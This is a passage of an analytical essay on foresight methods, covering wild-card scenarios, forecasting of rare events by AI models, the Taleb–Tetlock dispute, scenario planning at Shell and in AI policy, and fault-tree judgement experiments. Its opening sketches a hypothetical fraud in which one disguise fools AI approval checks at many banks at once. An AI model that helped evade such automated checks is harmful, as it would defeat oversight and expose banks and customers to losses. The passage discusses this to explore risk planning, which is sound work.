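Good early signs would be tests in which two models fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, a disguise that works on several developers' models without changes, and small frauds that the second model approved. There is already a more ambiguous sign. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 AI models about rare events in a simulated city, and all 24 put the probabilities too high on average. Models may share other weaknesses too, or this shared bias may have nothing to do with fraud.

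Reassuring test results would make the card less likely but would not rule it out, because thieves would look for a disguise that the tests had missed. A rule that every bank must hold transfers for four days unless a person has checked them could rule it out, because AI approval alone could not then release the money within three days. Working backwards from the loss also shows that it depends on no customer or employee raising the alarm in time, a condition the planners might have overlooked.

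### Singapore's programme

Singapore's government turned to these techniques because it was dissatisfied with scenario planning. It had used scenarios for about 15 years, but its planners judged that this had not helped them anticipate the September 11 attacks or the country's 2003 SARS outbreak. Peter Ho, the senior official behind the new programme, thought scenarios extrapolated in straight lines from what people already knew. He also worried about a world in which causes were harder to trace. After a security review in 2004, the government began to develop Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS), and it completed the basic system in October 2007.

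RAHS linked analysts in different ministries through a classified network. The analysts built models of a problem, such as the spread of a disease. Software then sorted incoming documents, compared them with patterns the analysts had described and displayed anything unusual. The aim was to warn of surprises two to five years ahead. Its designers decided against automatic alarms because fully automated systems elsewhere had produced too many false alarms. In a chapter of the National Security Coordination Secretariat's volume, Humera Khan identifies a significant gap in the modelling tools, which could represent a situation but could not simulate how it would develop.

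The same volume reports that ministries shared more information, universities tried the software and foreign governments took an interest. Ho argued that the project would more than justify its cost if it taught officials to think in less linear ways. But the volume lists neither warnings that came true nor surprises that RAHS missed. It appeared only a year after the basic system was ready, too soon to test warnings two to five years ahead, and was published by the office that ran the programme. Hines later named Singapore among the governments that had successfully adopted foresight across ministries, which supports the claim about cooperation but is no evidence that RAHS would have done better than scenarios at anticipating SARS.

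### Why a few hits prove little

Even a list of correct warnings would need careful reading. Imagine a team that publishes 50 independent wild cards, each with a 2% chance of happening in any given year. The chance that a particular card happens at least once in ten years is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183

Suppose a team lists 50 independent wild cards, each with a 2% chance of happening in any given year. It should expect about nine of them to happen within a decade. The chance of at least one hit in the first year is 64%, and the chance of no hits in the decade is only about 1 in 24,000. Another team could pick 50 different events of the same probability at random and expect the same nine hits. Nine hits would therefore show that the 2% estimates were about right, but not that the team had any skill at choosing events.

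Steinmüller uses similar arithmetic to argue in favour of wild cards. He writes that as the number of possible surprises grows, it becomes almost certain that some will happen. He is right, and this is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show that a given team has listed the ones that matter.

If several cards depend on the same cause, such as a war, the average is still nine but the spread is wider. One decade might bring two hits and another twenty.

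Vague wording raises the number of hits further. The Strategist's suggestions include "a large-scale synthetic biology accident", which does not specify how large or how harmful. If generous readings raise each wild card's yearly chance of counting as a hit from 2% to 5%, the expected number of hits rises from nine to 20, although the team has learned nothing more about the future. The Strategist's article gives the futurists' usual defence that such exercises do not aim at accuracy.

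### What language models add

Language models can produce wild cards in any quantity, so the question is whether they produce new ones. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran the most relevant experiment, reported in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. They designed an AI assistant in five workshops with 28 people, then tested it in ten more with 54 people. Teams listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and proposed remedies for the risks. Six teams considered a chatbot companion, and four considered a system for allocating donor kidneys.

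Some teams used a futures wheel, in which people ask what would follow from a development and then what would follow from that. Others used empathy mapping, in which people imagine what one affected person sees, thinks and feels. Half the teams could ask a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for hints, refinements of their ideas or examples of real incidents. Two of these teams worked on a blank canvas. Five raters with experience in law or AI engineering then scored each idea.

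For the chatbot, the assisted teams produced 48% more ideas, but most of the increase came from benefits and remedies. The number of risks rose only from 80 to 96. Raters found the assisted teams' risks more plausible, severe and probable than the unassisted teams' risks, but about equally novel (1.83 against 1.80 on a three-point scale). For the kidney system, the assistant made little difference to the quality of the risks, though raters judged them more specific to that use. Govers and colleagues also noticed that people's own risks were more often about society and the long term, whereas the AI mostly suggested failures of the model.

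More plausible and more probable risks are useful in an ordinary safety review, but a team looking for wild cards wants ideas that others have missed. On this evidence, the assistant helped more with ordinary review than with finding wild cards. The evidence is limited, because only one team worked on each combination of system, technique and AI access, and an unusually good team could account for a difference. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by now. Fewer than a quarter of the teams' ideas came directly from the assistant, so the experiment did not test what a model would produce alone.

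Other measurements are scarce. Govers and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies of AI tools for impact assessment and found that all the tools were for individuals and did not account for how teams work together. The novelty score in their own study measures how imaginative raters found an idea, but the raters may not know what others have already published. A stricter test would compare a model's scenarios with a dated catalogue, such as iKNOW's, and count how many were already in it.

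The evidence is better on whether models can judge how likely wild cards are. Lee and colleagues used a version of SimCity in which they could replay the same city 1,000 times and count how often an event occurred. They gave the models 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less. The average true probability was 1.5%, but the models' average estimates ranged from 5% to 30%. None did better than answering 5% every time.

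That comparison is a little unfair, because the constant answer relies on knowing that every event in the set is rare. Choosing only rare events also makes random errors look like overestimates, since there is more room to guess too high than too low. The more capable models' overestimates were smaller. Still, a team that used these models to rate its cards could easily mistake a 1-in-70 event for a 1-in-10 event.

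### Whether extreme events can have probabilities

Some critics think a better probability estimate would not help much. Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader who studies extreme events, argues that forecasters estimate the wrong quantity. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose teams won forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, replies that nobody can set priorities without probability estimates. The two tried to settle the matter together in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), but they have since disagreed even about what that paper said.

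Taleb's case is strongest for losses with fat tails, where a few enormous events account for most of the total. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, put pandemics and wars in this class. A forecaster may correctly judge the chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people and still know almost nothing about how many it would kill. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, express this in a formula. If K is a threshold and P(x) is the probability that the loss exceeds x, then

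expected loss from events above K = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term, which people tend to calculate, is the probability multiplied by the threshold. The second term covers everything beyond the threshold. If the threshold is a million deaths and its probability is 1%, the first term is 10,000 deaths. In the standard model of a fat tail, P(x) falls in proportion to x^−α, and the second term equals the first divided by α − 1. It adds 10,000 deaths if α = 2 and 100,000 if α = 1.1. If α is 1 or below, the sum has no finite value, and Taleb and colleagues estimate that α for pandemics is below 1. The world's population limits real deaths, which keeps the expected number finite, but that number still depends mostly on the very largest events. Two people who agree on the 1% can therefore have very different estimates of expected deaths.

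Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, objects to research showing that people overestimate rare events, because someone who puts the chance of a disaster too high may still underestimate the damage and so prepare too little. AI models could also overestimate the chance of a disaster while underestimating its damage.

To learn about extremes, Taleb recommends studying the shape of a distribution's tail, as Dutch engineers do when they design dykes for extreme sea levels rather than average ones. But this requires a record of comparable events. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a method for estimating an AI's worst result over many future tasks from a small sample, which also assumes that the sample and the later tasks come from the same distribution. The method may work for a model that guards a password in thousands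 of similar conversations. But we have no such sample for the joint failure of AI checks at 20 banks, so Taleb's preferred tools don't help much there either.

The best argument in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) is that serious preparation is expensive, so no government can prepare fully for every proposed threat. Anyone who chooses among threats is already judging their probabilities, even without writing down a number. Refusing to judge would let people with a frightening enough story veto any technology, whether genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some risk claims are frivolous, and they limit their demand for precaution to processes that multiply and threaten whole systems. Tetlock and colleagues answer that this limit does not establish how improbable a story must be before people may ignore it. Many AI wild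 cards, such as software that copies itself, would meet Taleb's criteria, so a probability threshold would still be needed for them.

Each side also gives an example of how much accuracy matters. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it would make to raise the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic was 10% rather than 1%. Both examples are fair, because a tenfold correction could change a decision about a wild card, but a small one rarely would.

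It is unknown whether forecasters can reliably make tenfold corrections. The tournaments asked about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefit of their methods may fall towards zero for rarer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* notes that most forecasts of existential risk by 2030 were very low. If no catastrophe happens by then, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% will look almost equally good.

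Planners can avoid part of the dispute by preparing in ways that work against many wild cards. Hines advises organisations to monitor the wild cards specific to their field and to keep one general disaster plan for the rest. The banks in the example could practise running for a week without AI approvals, which would be useful after a fraud, a cyberattack or an ordinary breakdown. They would need only a rough estimate of the chance that at least one of these will happen.

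## Building a set of scenarios

Scenario planners write a set of scenarios, each describing a whole future rather than a single event, as a wild card does. A neglected scenario can appear in the set only if the planners vary the right uncertainties.

### The two-driver workshop

*Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* (Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, 2017) describes the most widely used procedure, intuitive logics. In a workshop, people from an organisation list the forces, or drivers, that could affect it, under headings such as politics, economics and technology. They draw arrows from causes to effects and group the linked drivers into clusters. They rate each cluster by how much it would affect the organisation and how hard it is to predict. The two most important and uncertain clusters become the axes of a grid, and the participants write a story for each of its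 four corners.

Suppose the managers of a group of hospitals want to plan their use of AI diagnosis up to 2035. They list six drivers: the price of AI models, who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, patients' trust in AI, the shortage of doctors, the reliability of the models, and how well the hospitals can withstand cyberattacks. They decide that price and liability are the most uncertain and important, so they write four scenarios, one for each combination of cheap or expensive models and hospital or developer liability. They can then test a plan against these scenarios. For example, a ten-year contract at a fixed price would be a good choice if models became expensive, but would leave the hospitals overpaying if they became cheap.

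The procedure is quick, and people from any department can follow it. But if none of the managers remembers a serious cyberattack, they will probably rate that driver low, and all four stories may leave one out. Rowe and colleagues warn that recent experience influences which drivers people name, so the scenarios may be easy to imagine and unsurprising. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, add that the groups writing the four stories usually come from one organisation and see the world in similar ways. They recommend having another group criticise each finished story. They also point out that the basic method may produce no extreme scenarios, although these are often the most important.

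Rowe and colleagues prefer to start from an extreme outcome and work backwards, as some teams do for wild cards. They describe a British university whose staff imagined a large financial loss and traced it to a poor rating for teaching and a fall in overseas students after Brexit. The staff then looked for a different route to the same loss and imagined a snap election after which a new government abolished tuition fees and replaced them with too little public money. This route led to a worse outcome than the original loss, because many universities could go bankrupt at once. The staff concluded that universities should already be lobbying the Labour Party. By searching for causes a second time, they found a scenario they had missed the first time, but the example comes from the method's advocates, and nobody has checked its scenarios against later events.

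### What Shell's planners wrote before the oil shock

Shell is the standard success story of scenario planning, and its planners began with something very like the two-driver grid. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack, who led much of the work, describes a 1970 trial at the company's French business. The planners combined the supply of natural gas (large or small) with French oil policy (liberalised or unchanged). Wack found that combining obvious uncertainties "did not help much with decision making" and produced only simplistic, conflicting strategies. A later set of four scenarios for the whole company did not help either, because top management could see nothing to do about them.

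The planners then studied the people who would decide how much oil to produce. For each oil-producing country, they compared its reserves with the revenue it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not spend all the money that high production would bring. Indonesia, with a large population, needed the money but lacked the reserves. No country had both ample reserves and a strong reason to pump as much as consumers would want. Wack's team concluded that producers would hold back supply out of self-interest.

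In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two families. In the first family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement between the companies and the producers was due for renegotiation. Markets solved the problem in one version, governments in another, and nobody in the third. In the second family, there was enough oil. The planners wrote these scenarios mainly to show managers how much would have to go right for that to happen. One of them required what the planners called three miracles: huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to exhaust their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident that would require spare capacity.

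The crisis came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than in the scenarios. Arab producers imposed an embargo during a war between Israel and its neighbours, and prices rose steeply. None of the six scenarios centred on such a war, but the planners had noted that the world would soon have no spare capacity to absorb its effect on supply. On the scale of anticipation set out earlier, they described the economic mechanism but missed the trigger. Some managers also acted on the warning, though Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres did. The planners responded in 1973 with a new set of scenarios that treated the disruption as certain and left open only its timing, its size and how people would react.

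The case is good evidence that careful analysts could foresee the crisis, but much weaker evidence that writing scenarios enabled them to. Before Shell adopted scenarios as a planning method, its studies of the period to 2000 had already concluded that buyers would lose their advantage in the oil market. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, reports that its rival BP also foresaw that producers might restrict supply. The book describes how Wack and his followers turned the scenarios into a myth, and argues that Shell used them to persuade governments and the public of the dangers of letting producers control the market, so accurate warning was not their only purpose.

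Wack was judging his own work more than a decade later, and nobody knows how many other companies wrote scenarios without success. Wright and colleagues note that the popular literature mostly reports successes. Much of the method's fame comes from the belief that it predicted the 1973 oil shock, even if Shell-style planning "has never really been about predicting the future", as a 2013 article in *Harvard Business Review* claims.

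The case also provides little evidence about the workshops that most organisations now hold. In *strategy+business*, a participant at an anniversary celebration of the Shell work credited its insights to "years of deep research" and repeated rewriting. The magazine contrasts this with the usual workshop of three or four days. The part of Shell's work most like a modern workshop was the French grid, which Wack considered a failure.

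### Four stories out of 729

The hospital managers had six drivers. If each can take one of three states, such as low, medium or high, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. A workshop describes four of them, or about half of one per cent. Within a single corner of the grid, the four drivers that the managers did not choose can still combine in 3⁴ = 81 ways. Whoever writes the story for that corner picks one of the 81, perhaps without noticing the choice.

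That comparison exaggerates the problem, since some combinations are far more likely than others. Suppose each driver's three states have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the drivers are independent. The most likely combination has a probability of 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, and the next three have 2.3% each. A team that chose the four most likely combinations would cover only about 12% of the total probability.

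A scenario can also prepare people for futures that differ from it slightly. If a plan works just as well when any one driver turns out differently, each scenario covers itself and 12 neighbouring combinations. Four scenarios then cover at most 52 of the 729 combinations, or 7%. The uncovered combinations matter a great deal if the aim is to find a scenario that everyone else has overlooked, but less if the aim is to make managers think more flexibly.

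### Searching more of the combinations

Morphological analysis uses a computer to consider all the combinations. People still list the drivers and their states, then judge whether each pair of states from different drivers could exist together. With six drivers of three states each, this requires 135 judgements. The computer removes every combination that contains an impossible pair, and people choose scenarios from the rest.

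This is a large gain in coverage for a few hours' work, but a single judgement can remove many combinations. If the hospital managers decide that very cheap models and full liability for developers cannot go together, they rule out 81 combinations. They might be wrong, because a rich developer could accept both for several years to drive out its competitors. In that case, morphological analysis would have led them to overlook a scenario systematically.

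In cross-impact balance, people judge how strongly each state of one driver encourages or discourages each state of another, for example on a scale from −3 to +3. They judge each pair of drivers in both directions because the influences can differ, so the same six drivers require 270 judgements. For each combination of states, the computer adds up the influences on each driver and keeps the combination only if every driver is already in the state that the others encourage most. This can reveal indirect effects that people would miss when considering one pair at a time.

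But a search for stable combinations can miss futures that keep changing. Suppose fast AI progress makes accidents common, common accidents bring strict regulation, and strict regulation slows progress. Slow progress then makes accidents rare, regulators relax, and progress speeds up again. The three drivers have two states each, which gives eight combinations, and in every one at least one driver is under pressure to change. The search returns nothing, although a cycle of booms and crackdowns is plausible. Analysts would find the cycle only if they also followed how each combination leads to the next.

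Scenario discovery, which researchers at RAND developed, is a method for finding the conditions under which a plan fails. Suppose a government plans to inspect every powerful AI model before its release. Analysts build a computer model of the inspection service and run it 1,000 times with different numbers of inspectors, releases and weeks per inspection. They count a run as a failure if the service falls more than three months behind, which happens in 120 runs. An algorithm then searches for a simple description that fits many failures and few successes. It might select runs with more than 30 releases a year and inspections longer than six weeks. Those two conditions become the scenario. If 100 runs meet both conditions and 84 of them are failures, the scenario has a sensitivity of 70% (84 of the 120 failures) and a precision of 84% (84 of the 100 runs).

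Officials would then know which two numbers to watch, but the scores apply only to runs of the computer model. People have to supply the plan, the definition of failure, the equations and the range of each input. If the equations assume that every powerful model is eventually released, no number of runs will reveal the case where a developer keeps its strongest models for its own use and inspectors never see them.

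### How think tanks and governments build AI sets

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used morphological analysis to write scenarios for policymakers. CFG describes the method in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* and is unusually open about what it left out. The British government used the same technique for its AI scenarios for 2030, which CFG took as support for its choice.

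CFG's team began with 25 drivers and kept nine, each a yes-or-no question. Two are about what AI can do: whether AI agents can reliably carry out ordinary office tasks, and whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Two are about safety: whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, and whether developers know how to make very capable systems share their goals. Three are about competition: whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rivals, whether any developer leads all others by at least a year, and whether the American and Chinese governments are in an all-out race. The last two are whether the weights of a very large model are public and whether at least 20 countries or regions have signed a binding safety agreement.

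The team did not vary drivers that it considered mainly causes or consequences of these nine. The causes included a public backlash, a global economic crisis, poor security at AI companies and a conflict that cuts off chips from Taiwan. The consequences included job losses and rapid adoption. Excluded drivers can still appear in the stories, and one scenario includes an invasion of Taiwan. But no combination of the nine represents an invasion that happens for other reasons while AI progress is slow. CFG left out security partly because stolen models might become public, a possibility the nine drivers already cover. However, a government that stole a model and kept it secret would create a different scenario.

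Nine yes-or-no drivers make 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked at pairs and groups of three, discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. It revised the drafts with advice from 20 experts. It did not assign probabilities. CFG lists four rules for discarding combinations, which cut the 512 to 210 when applied strictly.

One rule removes worlds in which a very large model is public and nobody misuses it on a large scale. CFG says it excluded these worlds because they were less relevant to policy, not because it considered them unlikely. Another rule removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, by excluding an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. The reason given is that governments would not see AI as urgent enough. That is open to doubt, since governments could race because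 they expect such automation soon, whether or not it arrives.

A third rule removes worlds in which one developer leads all others by a year, the American lead over China is under a year, and there is no international agreement. CFG treats this combination as a contradiction, but by its own definitions all three conditions would be true if a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone. The team may have had good reasons to think that unlikely in early 2025, but because the rule removed it as impossible, a reader of the finished scenarios would have no reason to look for it.

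This criticism is possible only because CFG published its rules, whereas most workshops leave no record of the futures they discarded. CFG's set also covers far more than a two-driver grid or a single story such as *AI 2027*. But the team chose scenarios for their relevance to current policy debates, which favours subjects that policymakers already discuss and so weakens the set as a search for neglected scenarios.

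### Polyscene and the wars of 2021–2025

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balance produce end states, but people still have to work out how the world gets there. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. Planning software normally looks for a way to reach a given goal, but Polyscene searches for every distinct outcome that a short chain of events can produce.

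In a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, for example, the oil cartel starts out united and the Middle East is at peace. Five events are possible: war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, the cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, and the American economy grows. Each event has conditions. An embargo, for instance, can happen only if the cartel is united and the United States has already resupplied Israel. There are 14 possible chains of at most three events, including the one in which nothing happens.

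Polyscene then applies rules for what makes a good scenario. Every action must serve the interests of whoever takes it or respond to someone else's action. Events must connect to each other, and the ending must change something the organisation cares about and differ from what it expected. Ten of the 14 chains fail because a war or a split in the cartel leads to no other event. Two more fail because they leave America's ability to buy oil unchanged. The two remaining chains are a war followed by resupply and an embargo, and a split in the cartel followed by growth. Abdelwahed and colleagues chose the events in this example knowing about the real embargo, so the example illustrates the method but does not test it.

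Abdelwahed and colleagues' main case covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which form 15 pairs. They wrote 65 types of action, from public statements to attacks, and classified relations between each pair as neutral, tense, hostile or at war. They took the starting relations from a database of world news for the week before 1 January 2021. With at most five events per scenario, the software found eight outcomes, and five of the pairs are at war in at least one of them. The researchers then checked which pairs had fought by 1 January 2026.

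| Pair | Relations at the start | At war in the set | Fought by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Hostile | Yes | Yes |
| Iran–United States | Hostile | Yes | Yes |
| Iran–Ukraine | Hostile | Yes | No |
| Russia–Ukraine | Tense | Yes | Yes |
| Russia–United States | Tense | Yes | No |
| Russia–Israel | Tense | No | No |
| China–United States | Tense | No | No |
| The other eight pairs | Neutral | No | No |

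All three wars are in the set, so its sensitivity is 100%. Its precision is 60%, against a base rate of 20%. Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars with a probability of

5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13 = 0.022

or about 2%. That looks impressive, but random choice is a very weak competitor. Seven pairs were already tense or hostile at the start, and all three wars came from those seven. Picking five of the seven at random would include all three wars 29% of the time. Most of the apparent skill may therefore come from the news data, which showed who was already on bad terms. An expert asked in January 2021 for the likeliest wars among these six countries might well have named the same three.

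The limit of five events also favours wars that were already close, even though Abdelwahed and colleagues say that familiar futures get no advantage because the software does not rank scenarios. A hostile pair of countries needs only to mass forces and strike, while a tense pair needs a threat first and a neutral pair needs still more steps. A short limit therefore excludes wars between countries on good terms first, and these are the surprises that people are most likely to neglect.

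The stories are less accurate than the list of pairs. In the scenario for Russia and Ukraine, Russia makes demands and later masses forces before it attacks, as it did in 2021 and 2022. But Ukraine asks Iran for help, whereas Iran actually supplied Russia with drones. In the simplest scenario for Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first. In June 2025, the United States instead struck Iranian nuclear sites after Israel had attacked Iran, and Iran then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. Another scenario comes closer, with war between Iran and Israel leading to an American strike. By the stricter grades of anticipation, the set included all three wars but got only parts of their mechanisms right.

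### What hindsight may have contributed

Abdelwahed and colleagues built Polyscene after the wars had happened and do not present the comparison as a standalone test. As precautions, they ended the news data before the start date and set the thresholds for tense and hostile relations using weeks in 2020. The five-event limit does not explain the result, because a limit of four puts the same five pairs at war.

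The choice of countries is a bigger problem. Of the world's nearly 19,000 pairs of countries, very few fought each other in those five years. Among the six countries in the study, three of the 15 pairs did. Someone choosing six countries in January 2021 might have left out Ukraine or included India and Pakistan. Knowing where wars later broke out makes it much easier to choose a group with wars for the software to find.

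Abdelwahed and colleagues also supplied tables of facts missing from the news, such as alliances, the reach of each country's weapons, and which states want to overturn the existing order. They dated the entries to the right period, but it is easier to judge in 2026 which states wanted to overturn the order in 2020 than it was in 2020. The rules for when a country may threaten or attack another also involve many choices, and a small change to one of them could add or remove a war. Nothing suggests they adjusted these choices to get the right answer, but knowing the outcome can influence people even when they try to ignore it.

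The definition of war also changed between the start and the scoring. At the start, a pair counted as at war only if the news database recorded at least 280 uses of force in each direction within a week. For the scoring, it was enough that each side had struck the other's forces or territory. Abdelwahed and colleagues explain that nobody could apply the stricter test to news from five years ahead. If the brief exchange between Iran and the United States did not count, there would be two wars instead of three, and a random choice of five pairs would include both almost 10% of the time.

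A test would avoid these problems if the researchers fixed the countries, tables and rules before the events. Polyscene is well suited to such a test, since anyone with the software could publish a set of scenarios today and compare it with what happens later.

### What the shipping case missed

Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied Polyscene to shipping through the Suez and Panama canals, the Strait of Hormuz and Baltimore's port. They asked whether each route would close, whether ships would divert, and whether a factory that depended on the route would stop production. The software found three outcomes per route, 12 in all. The team excluded the container ship *Ever Given*'s blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 because they had used it to set their thresholds. Of the other 11 outcomes, three had happened by January 2026, a precision of 27%.

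The Suez set includes the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the factory shutdowns that followed, which mattered most to manufacturers. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because parts and materials arrived late. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock of parts, which already exceeds the limit of five events. Raising the limit to seven added no new outcomes. The model also treats each late delivery as one event, however long the delay, so a single very long delay cannot stop a factory as quickly as it might in reality.

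Some of the correct outcomes had the wrong causes. In the set, ships diverted from the Red Sea because of a Suez Canal blockage that the authorities later cleared, whereas the real ships diverted because of attacks. In Panama, a drought reduced traffic through the canal, and the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across the country by rail. Polyscene's scenario again started with a blockage, and the ships went around South America. The model included drought but no railway, so the software could not have found Maersk's solution however many chains it searched. A manufacturer that used the set to prepare for Panama would have planned for a long voyage and might never have considered rail.

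## What scenario exercises do to people's judgement

A set of scenarios can miss the event that matters and still be worth writing if the work improves how people think about the future. Planners often defend their exercises this way, but they need evidence that the exercises make people notice possibilities they had left out without distorting their sense of how likely each one is. Psychologists have studied both effects, though usually with tasks much simpler than a scenario workshop. One of the best-known experiments used the example of a car that would not start.

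### A diagram with missing branches

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they first published in 1978. They asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed at least a minute because a car failed to start, and to estimate how many of the delays were due to each cause shown in a diagram. The full diagram, which engineers call a fault tree, had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, with specific faults listed under each. A seventh category covered all other problems.

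One group saw the full diagram, and two smaller groups saw versions with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the main categories probably did not cover all the possibilities. The table gives each group's average estimates, as percentages of all failures.

| Cause | Full diagram (93 students) | First short version (29) | Second short version (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
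| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | missing |
| Starting system | 19.5 | missing | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | missing | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1 | missing | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other problems" if consistent with the first group | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The first short version of the diagram left out the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students who saw the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to these causes, so the share assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%. It rose only to 14%, about a sixth of the necessary increase. In the second short version, it rose by a little over a quarter of the necessary amount. People assigned most of the missing share to the causes still shown.

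The 46.8% comes from other students' guesses, not the true share of failures, so the experiment shows that people's estimates depend on the list in front of them, but not which estimates were right. A follow-up study found that people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars failed to start less often overall, so an incomplete list of dangers can make the total danger seem smaller.

Slovic and colleagues repeated the test on 29 professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Those who saw the first short version put "all other problems" at 21.5%, while the answers of mechanics who saw the full diagram implied 44.1%. The mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment, compared with 16% for students who saw the same version, so the researchers' description of the mechanics as almost as insensitive as laypeople seems harsh. The samples were small, but *Ease of Recall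 vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laypeople, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, although they still adjusted too little.

### Why people overlook what is missing

The possible explanations have different implications for foresight. People may fail to think of unlisted causes, which psychologists call an availability effect. They may also file a missing cause under a remaining branch. For example, someone could count a corroded cable as a battery problem if the diagram has no branch for the starting system. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included every major cause, in which case a low estimate for "all other problems" would be sensible.

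Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations for the underestimation. They varied how credible the story behind the diagram was, and separately studied which causes people could think of and how they sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguous categories made it worse when the designers could not remove the ambiguity. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, even though people had clear expectations of what a credible diagram should contain. Since trust in the list does not cause the error, people need help thinking of what is missing, and a warning that the list may be incomplete is unlikely to help much.

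Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that availability and the other earlier explanations are incomplete. They propose that people begin by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The fault-tree results fit this idea well. In the full diagram, the three branches that were later removed and "all other problems" are four of the seven categories, or 57%. In a short version, "all other problems" is one of four categories, or 25%. With equal shares, the total for these problems would therefore fall by 32 percentage points. The actual falls were 33 points in one version and 38 in the other.

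The effect appears to be real, though perhaps smaller than the early studies suggested. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Ding and Feldman repeated a related 2003 experiment in 2025 and found mostly the same effects, but weaker. Fox and Clemen found less bias among people who knew the subject well, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

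If people start by giving every branch on a list an equal share of probability, adding a scenario as a new branch raises its estimated probability whether or not the evidence supports it. This helps people promote far-fetched scenarios to officials as much as it helps them promote neglected ones. Slovic and colleagues give the example of biologists who drew public attention to the hypothetical danger of genetically engineered organisms escaping from laboratories. The biologists won praise at first, but the debate then became heated, and the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. Slovic and colleagues conclude that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence.

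A scenario workshop, like a short fault tree, lists only some of the possibilities. A planning team that picks two drivers and writes four stories usually has no category for everything else. The car experiment suggests that people who study the four stories will give too little thought to other futures, even if the introduction warns that the set is incomplete. But the students and mechanics in that experiment judged a diagram somebody else had drawn. People who spend days drawing up their own list may search harder for what is missing, which the experiment did not test.

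### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book is best known for a study that ran for almost 20 years. Tetlock typically gave experts three possible outcomes of a political or economic question and asked how likely each one was (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). He found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily, made better predictions than "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory.

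Scenario consultants promise to make their clients think more like foxes. They ask people to imagine a wider range of futures and to write a full story of how each could come about. Tetlock tried this on both foxes and hedgehogs, with questions that included whether Quebec would secede from Canada. After imagining more outcomes in more detail, the experts gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The foxes were more affected than the hedgehogs. In *Mind Wide Open*, the economist Bryan Caplan calls this a fascinating exception to Tetlock's main finding that foxes are better predictors.

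In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a government will require licences for the most powerful AI models before 2030, and an 80% chance that it will not. She writes four stories that end with a licence law, each with a different main cause: an accident, an election, a cyberattack or a court ruling. Each story is detailed enough to seem possible, so she gives each a 15% chance. She also writes two stories without a law and gives each a 45% chance. Her estimates now add up to 60% for a law and 90% for no law, a total of 150%.

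When the analyst judged "a licence law" as a single outcome, she thought of only one or two ways it could happen. The stories gave her no new evidence about licences, but each reminded her of another way, and she judged each one on its own without taking its probability from the others. Foxes are more vulnerable to this than hedgehogs because they are willing to consider every story on its merits, while a hedgehog can reject stories that contradict a favourite theory before giving them any weight.

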